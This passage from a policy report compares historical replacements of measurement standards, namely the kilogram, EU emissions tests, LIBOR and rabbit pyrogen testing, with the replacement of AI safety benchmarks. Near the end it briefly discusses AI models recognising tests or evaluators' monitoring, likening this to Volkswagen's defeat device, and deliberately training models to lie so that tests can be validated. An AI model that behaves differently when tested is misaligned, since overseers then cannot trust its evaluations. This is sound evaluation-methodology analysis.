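| BBQ | 2021 | 2023, in research by Anthropic | No; Anthropic still used it in September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | October 2024, in Anthropic's results for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2026, by OpenAI |
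| Agent Red Teaming (ART) | 2025 | Several Claude releases before June 2026 | June 2026, as Anthropic's main comparison for prompt injection |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | February 2026, when OpenAI recommended it | July 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the recommendation |

SWE-bench Verified took about two months to appear in a competitor's launch results. It had a well-known predecessor and an automatic grader, which many safety tests lack. The dates show only when developers reported scores, not when a score first changed a release decision. Of the benchmarks compared here, only BBQ and ART are safety tests.

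Among the retired tests in the table, Verified lasted 18 months, Pro lasted 10, and METR replaced its first task suite after 10, an average of about a year. That average is too low for AI benchmarks as a whole because it excludes MMLU and BBQ, which people still use after at least five years. The table also leaves out tests that never caught on, which are probably the majority, judging by Solanke's catalogue.

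### The kilogram

From 1889 until 2019, a kilogram was by definition the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Scientists wanted to define it through the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in physics, so that any well-equipped laboratory could produce its own kilogram. They had two very different ways to do this. A Kibble balance (formerly called a watt balance) compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, and the X-ray crystal density method determines the mass of a silicon sphere from the number of atoms in it.

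In 2005, five scientists proposed changing the definition of the kilogram almost immediately. *Foundation for the redefinition of the kilogram* (Richard, 2016) explains why specialists in mass measurement objected. The two methods disagreed by nearly one part in a million, or about a milligram per kilogram. Their committee, the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), wanted laboratories to be able to produce a kilogram to within 20 micrograms, a fiftieth of that gap.

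The committee set conditions for the change and revised them as the experiments improved. The final version, CCM (2013), had four:

- At least three independent experiments, including both methods, had to give consistent values of the Planck constant, each with an uncertainty of no more than 5 parts in 100 million.
- At least one of them had to have an uncertainty of no more than 2 parts in 100 million.
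- Laboratories had to compare their mass standards with the old cylinder as directly as possible.
- They had to validate the procedures for producing the new kilogram and passing it on to users.

The uncertainty limits reflected the needs of the weighing industry and the officials who regulate scales. The committee also drew up a timetable in 2013 that led to a decision in 2018.

The experiments didn't agree in time. Some of the eight results available in 2017 differed by as much as four standard uncertainties, according to *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026). CCM (2017) nevertheless listed the 2013 conditions as met. It left out the word "consistent" when it restated the condition on three experiments, and acknowledged in a separate paragraph that recent results had failed the standard statistical test of consistency. The committee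 recommended going ahead because it expected the final value to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. Governments approved the change in a resolution of their General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM, 2018), which set 20 May 2019 as the starting date.

The decision was defensible, but the committee had plainly relaxed its most important condition as the deadline approached. Laboratories have had to work around the disagreement ever since. They kept using the old cylinder's mass as their reference until February 2021, then moved to a "consensus value", which combines results from several countries. They can't each rely on their own experiment until the results agree well enough. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) report the latest comparison, among ten institutes, in *Realization of the kilogram*. The gap between the Canadian and German results had fallen from 50 micrograms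 in the previous round to 28.

The committee also lets the consensus value change by only 5 micrograms at once. In 2026, the average result was 14.9 micrograms below the old kilogram, but the previous value was 7, so the committee chose 12. This limit protects people who need stable weights. A similar limit on an AI safety score would be dangerous, because the score should reflect the full size of a sudden rise in measured risk.

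### The European car emissions test

Europe's old laboratory test for car emissions began as a slow urban drive. In the 1990s, the EU added a faster section that reached 120 km/h for 11 seconds, according to ICCT (2014), a research organisation that studies transport emissions. The resulting test was called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Between 2009 and 2015, a United Nations body developed its replacement, the Worldwide harmonized Light-duty vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP).

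Carmakers had legal carbon dioxide targets based on the old test, so the EU had to convert the targets as well as change the test. The law required "comparable stringency" under the two procedures. A manufacturer that met its old target was also supposed to meet its new one (European Commission, 2017).

The EU kept the old targets until 2020 and gave every newly approved car a result on both scales. To avoid testing each car twice, it used a computer model called CO2MPAS. According to the European Commission, the model used a car's technical details and its results on the new test (WLTP) to calculate how the result would have differed on the old test. The procedure described in European Commission (2016) also included some physical tests. Targets based on the new test replaced the old ones in 2021.

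The regulation that introduced the conversion tool, European Commission (2017), warned that it might be too inaccurate for cars with some advanced technologies.

The overlap also gave manufacturers an incentive to report higher emissions on the new test. The EU planned to set its later targets as percentage cuts from a starting point based on 2020 results. If cars averaged 115 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the new test but manufacturers declared 120, a 15% cut would set the target at 102 grams instead of 98. In 2018, the Commission found signs that some manufacturers were declaring higher figures than they had measured, and EU lawmakers decided to base the starting point on measured values.

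AI developers could have the same incentive if a bridging study set the threshold for future safeguards. A company whose model scored low on the new test of dangerous abilities, or that reported its results selectively, might get a more convenient threshold. Outside evaluators should therefore run the models in any study used to convert a legal or company limit.

### The dollar interest-rate benchmark

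LIBOR was an interest rate based on what large banks said it would cost them to borrow. Payments on loans, mortgages and financial contracts around the world depended on it. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators found that banks had tried to manipulate it. Banks also did very little of the borrowing that LIBOR was supposed to measure, so the figures they submitted were often based on judgment.

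In November 2014, the Federal Reserve convened an industry group, the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. According to its closing report, ARRC (2023), the group compared possible rates by the number and variety of transactions behind them, their transparency, and how well they would hold up in a crisis. The group did its own analysis even though LIBOR's administrator had declared that LIBOR met international principles. In June 2017, it chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. Those loans regularly exceed $1 trillion a day (ARRC, *Transition from LIBOR*).

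A month later, Andrew Bailey, then head of LIBOR's British regulator, warned that the rate might not exist after 2021. Many firms started to take the replacement seriously but kept using LIBOR. ARRC's *Progress Report* (2021) estimates that contracts using dollar LIBOR were worth $199 trillion at the end of 2016 and $223 trillion at the end of 2020. This looks like excess inertia, since a trader who switched early would have had fewer people to trade with.

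Regulators told banks to stop signing new dollar LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021, and in March 2021 the administrator announced final dates for the rate itself. Dealers also agreed to move together on 26 July 2021, when they began following a recommendation to use SOFR by default for ordinary interest-rate swaps with each other. SOFR soon accounted for 80–100% of that trading and about 40% of risk in the wider swaps market (ARRC, *Year-End Progress Report*, 2021). By September 2022, its share of the wider market was around 90% (ARRC, *September 8 Meeting Readout*, 2022). The deadline and the agreed date were so close that it's hard to say how much each contributed to the switch.

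The main dollar LIBOR rates ended on 30 June 2023, 18 months after Bailey's original date and five years after SOFR became available. Some old contracts still couldn't switch, so regulators kept a temporary "synthetic" LIBOR running until 30 September 2024 (Bank of England, *The end of LIBOR*, 2024).

The worst problem was that most contracts had no workable instructions for LIBOR's permanent disappearance. Many covered only a gap of a few days. Some floating-rate bonds would have kept paying the last published rate until they matured, and some business loans would have become much more expensive. Preventing this took new contract terms, years of negotiation and an act of Congress. The committee eventually recommended contracts that name a replacement in advance, because leaving the parties to agree on one later was harder to implement.

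AI developers' safety frameworks could include the same kind of clause, stating in advance which safeguards apply if a test named in the framework stops working. Otherwise, the developer would have to negotiate a new rule just when it wants to release a model.

### The rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants

Drug companies used to check injectable medicines for pyrogens (contaminants that cause fever) by injecting samples into rabbits and taking their temperature. The monocyte-activation test instead measures whether human immune cells react to the sample.

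An EU centre for alternatives to animal testing coordinated the formal validation. Laboratories tested coded samples to which the organisers had added known amounts of endotoxin, a pyrogen (fever-causing substance) from bacteria. The organisers could then check the results against those amounts instead of assuming the rabbit test was always right. In 2006, the centre's scientific committee endorsed five tests based on human cells. But the endorsement covered only endotoxin, which another laboratory method could already detect, and companies mainly needed the rabbits for other pyrogens.

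The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets legal quality standards for medicines, accepted the monocyte-activation test as an alternative to the rabbit test in 2010, according to the trade article *PharmEuropa*. Many companies kept using rabbits. In June 2021, the pharmacopoeia's governing commission decided to end the rabbit test within about five years. It published replacement rules for comment in February 2023 and adopted 57 revised texts in June 2024, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *European Pharmacopoeia makes milestone pyrogen testing commitment*.

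Even then, the test still used about 400,000 rabbits a year worldwide. EDQM, which publishes the pharmacopoeia, acknowledges in its press release *European Pharmacopoeia bids adieu to rabbit pyrogen test in its monographs* (2024) that the test was still widely used despite repeated attempts to persuade companies to switch. The pharmacopoeia removed the test on 1 January 2026, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Endotoxin testing milestone reached with European Pharmacopoeia's animal shift*.

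Some of the delay had nothing to do with doubts about the new method. *The End for the Rabbit Test*, a 2021 article, mentions that some countries still required the rabbit test before approving a drug, so a company selling there had to keep using it whatever Europe decided. An AI company could easily face the same problem if California accepted a new test while the EU or China still expected the old one.

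### What shortened the transitions

The total time depends heavily on where one starts counting. Work on a new definition of the kilogram began decades before the 2005 proposal, for example. The time from a dated plan to the switch is easier to compare:

| Measure replaced | Serious work or first approval | Dated plan | Switch | Time from plan to switch | Period with both measures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
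| Kilogram | 2005 proposal | 2013 | May 2019 | About 6 years | Old cylinder remained the practical reference until 2021 |
| Car emissions test | 2009 | 2017 | 2021 | About 4 years | 2017–2020 |
| Dollar LIBOR | 2014 | July 2017 | June 2023 | About 6 years | 2018–2023 |
| Rabbit test | 2010 approval of an alternative | June 2021 | January 2026 | About 4½ years | 2010–2025 |

Each of the four switches took roughly four to six years once somebody had set a date. That range is surprisingly narrow for such different fields, but with only four cases it could be chance. All four switches succeeded, so a fair estimate of how long acceptance takes would also include new measures that people argued about for 20 years and then abandoned.

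Among the factors that may shorten acceptance, an official end date for the old measure has the best support. LIBOR use kept growing through several years of warnings, and companies kept testing on rabbits for more than a decade after they could have stopped. In both cases, the old measure disappeared only when an authority was about to remove it. The kilogram and the car test also had end dates, but neither had a long period without one for comparison.

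A public failure helped start the LIBOR transition, but it can't have been enough to finish it, because contracts using LIBOR increased after the manipulation became public. The other three transitions didn't begin with a comparable scandal, so LIBOR is the only evidence for this factor. It is also the only evidence that a whole market can move quickly on an agreed date.

The kilogram is the only case here in which the new measure had to meet detailed numerical conditions before adoption. These conditions probably prolonged the process at first, since the 2005 proposal would have changed the definition much sooner. Their main benefit was that laboratories knew which experiments to improve and by how much. The EU's rule on comparable stringency and the ARRC's selection criteria gave some guidance but left far more to judgment.

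Independent replication mattered for the kilogram and the rabbit test. It makes a new measure more credible, but neither case shows that it speeds up the switch. In the kilogram's case, replication revealed a disagreement that has kept a temporary arrangement in place for years, though this is better than discovering later that two countries' kilograms don't match.

All four transitions had a period of overlap, so they can't show what would have happened without one. An overlap gave people time to convert targets, contracts and equipment, but without an end date it also let them put off the work, as the rabbit test's 15 years alongside an approved alternative suggest. For an AI benchmark, the overlap should begin with a published end date and a short list of acceptable reasons for extending it.

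### Why waiting for real outcomes is slow

None of these four transitions depended on waiting to see which measure better predicted serious harm. Better prediction of serious harm would be the most convincing evidence for a new AI safety test, but demonstrating it can require a very large number of cases.

Suppose researchers apply an old and a new test to the same cases and later learn the truth about each one. Only the new test is right in 25% of cases, and only the old test is right in 15%. In the remaining 60%, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't show which test is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 40% and checks whether the split between the two tests is too uneven to attribute to chance.

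If *b* is the share of cases where only the new test is right and *c* is the share where only the old one is, the number of cases needed is approximately:

n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Here the calculation is:

n = [1.96√0.40 + 0.84√0.39]² / 0.10² ≈ 310

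The answer depends mostly on how much better the new test is:

| Only the new test is right | Only the old test is right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | About 33 |
| 25% | 15% | About 310 |
| 21% | 19% | About 7,800 |

A few dozen cases are enough to recognise a dramatic improvement. Recognising a modest one takes 310 cases, which would be manageable if the outcomes were common and quick to check, such as whether a model's code runs.

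Comparing the two tests on serious harms is much harder because those harms are rare. Researchers need about 310 harmful conversations to compare how well the tests catch them. Safe conversations don't count toward that total because they can reveal only false alarms. At the rate of six in 600 found in the Ash chatbot audit described earlier, clinicians would have to read about 31,000 conversations to find 310 harmful ones. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, they would have to read about 3.1 million.

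Collecting enough cases takes longer if each case is a whole model, as in a test of whether a model is safe to release. Suppose developers release 40 advanced models a year and 5% of them eventually cause a serious incident. Researchers would need 155 years to collect 310 models that caused one. Even if they also counted the harmless models, they would need nearly eight years to reach 310.

Neither test would still be useful by then. Developers sometimes replace a model within two months, so a customer may have changed models before researchers know what the previous one did. The researchers can't assume that a result from 310 conversations with one model holds for all models, because the new test might be better at catching that model's particular faults and worse at catching the next model's.

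The validation of the rabbit test's replacement suggests a quicker approach. Researchers could train some models to have known faults, such as lying about whether they ran a program, and mix them with ordinary models. Testers who don't know which is which would run both the established test and the new one on them. This could produce dozens of cases in weeks, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. But a fault planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. The result would also apply only to the kinds of fault researchers planted, just as the 2006 endorsement applied only to endotoxin.

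Researchers can also study minor failures that happen often. OpenAI's comparison of simulated and real conversations did this, using the huge number of replies its models produce. A test that predicts small deceptions may also predict dangerous ones, but somebody would have to make that case separately.

### How AI differs

Laboratories that measured the kilogram or tested medicines for contamination could spend years improving their methods because what they were measuring stayed much the same. The old kilogram's mass changed by micrograms, and neither its mass nor the contamination in a medicine changed in response to being tested.

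Car tests and interest rate benchmarks are closer to AI evaluations. Carmakers design cars with the official test in mind, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Banks could profit by submitting false LIBOR figures. In both cases people had a stake in the result, which better measurement alone would not have removed.

SOFR dealt with this partly by using real transactions instead of figures that banks submitted. The nearest equivalent in AI is to measure how models behave in ordinary use and let outsiders check the records. That would make it harder for a developer to prepare for the test. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because developers control the records and a model might recognise how evaluators monitor it.

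Unlike a car or a bank, an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. At Volkswagen, an engineer had to write the software that recognised the emissions test. Two AI measures that agree during the overlap can also diverge later, when a new model recognises one of them more easily. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison for new models every few months, whereas laboratories repeat theirs for the kilogram every few years.

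The four-to-six-year timetable is a poor forecast for AI benchmarks, many of which would be out of date before such a transition finished. Much of that time was spent on work that a benchmark doesn't require, such as building physical instruments and rewriting trillions of dollars' worth of contracts. Running two benchmarks on the same model may take only days, and checking a sample of their questions perhaps a few weeks. OpenAI reported both sets of its forbidden-content tests in the GPT-5 system card, and only the harder set in the GPT-5.1 card about three months later.

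The older timetables are most relevant to legal recognition. The EU requested AI standards in May 2023, and the main ones were still unfinished in late 2026. A developer could start reporting results from a new test within weeks and rely on it within months if an independent audit went well, but may then wait years before it has the same legal standing as the old one.
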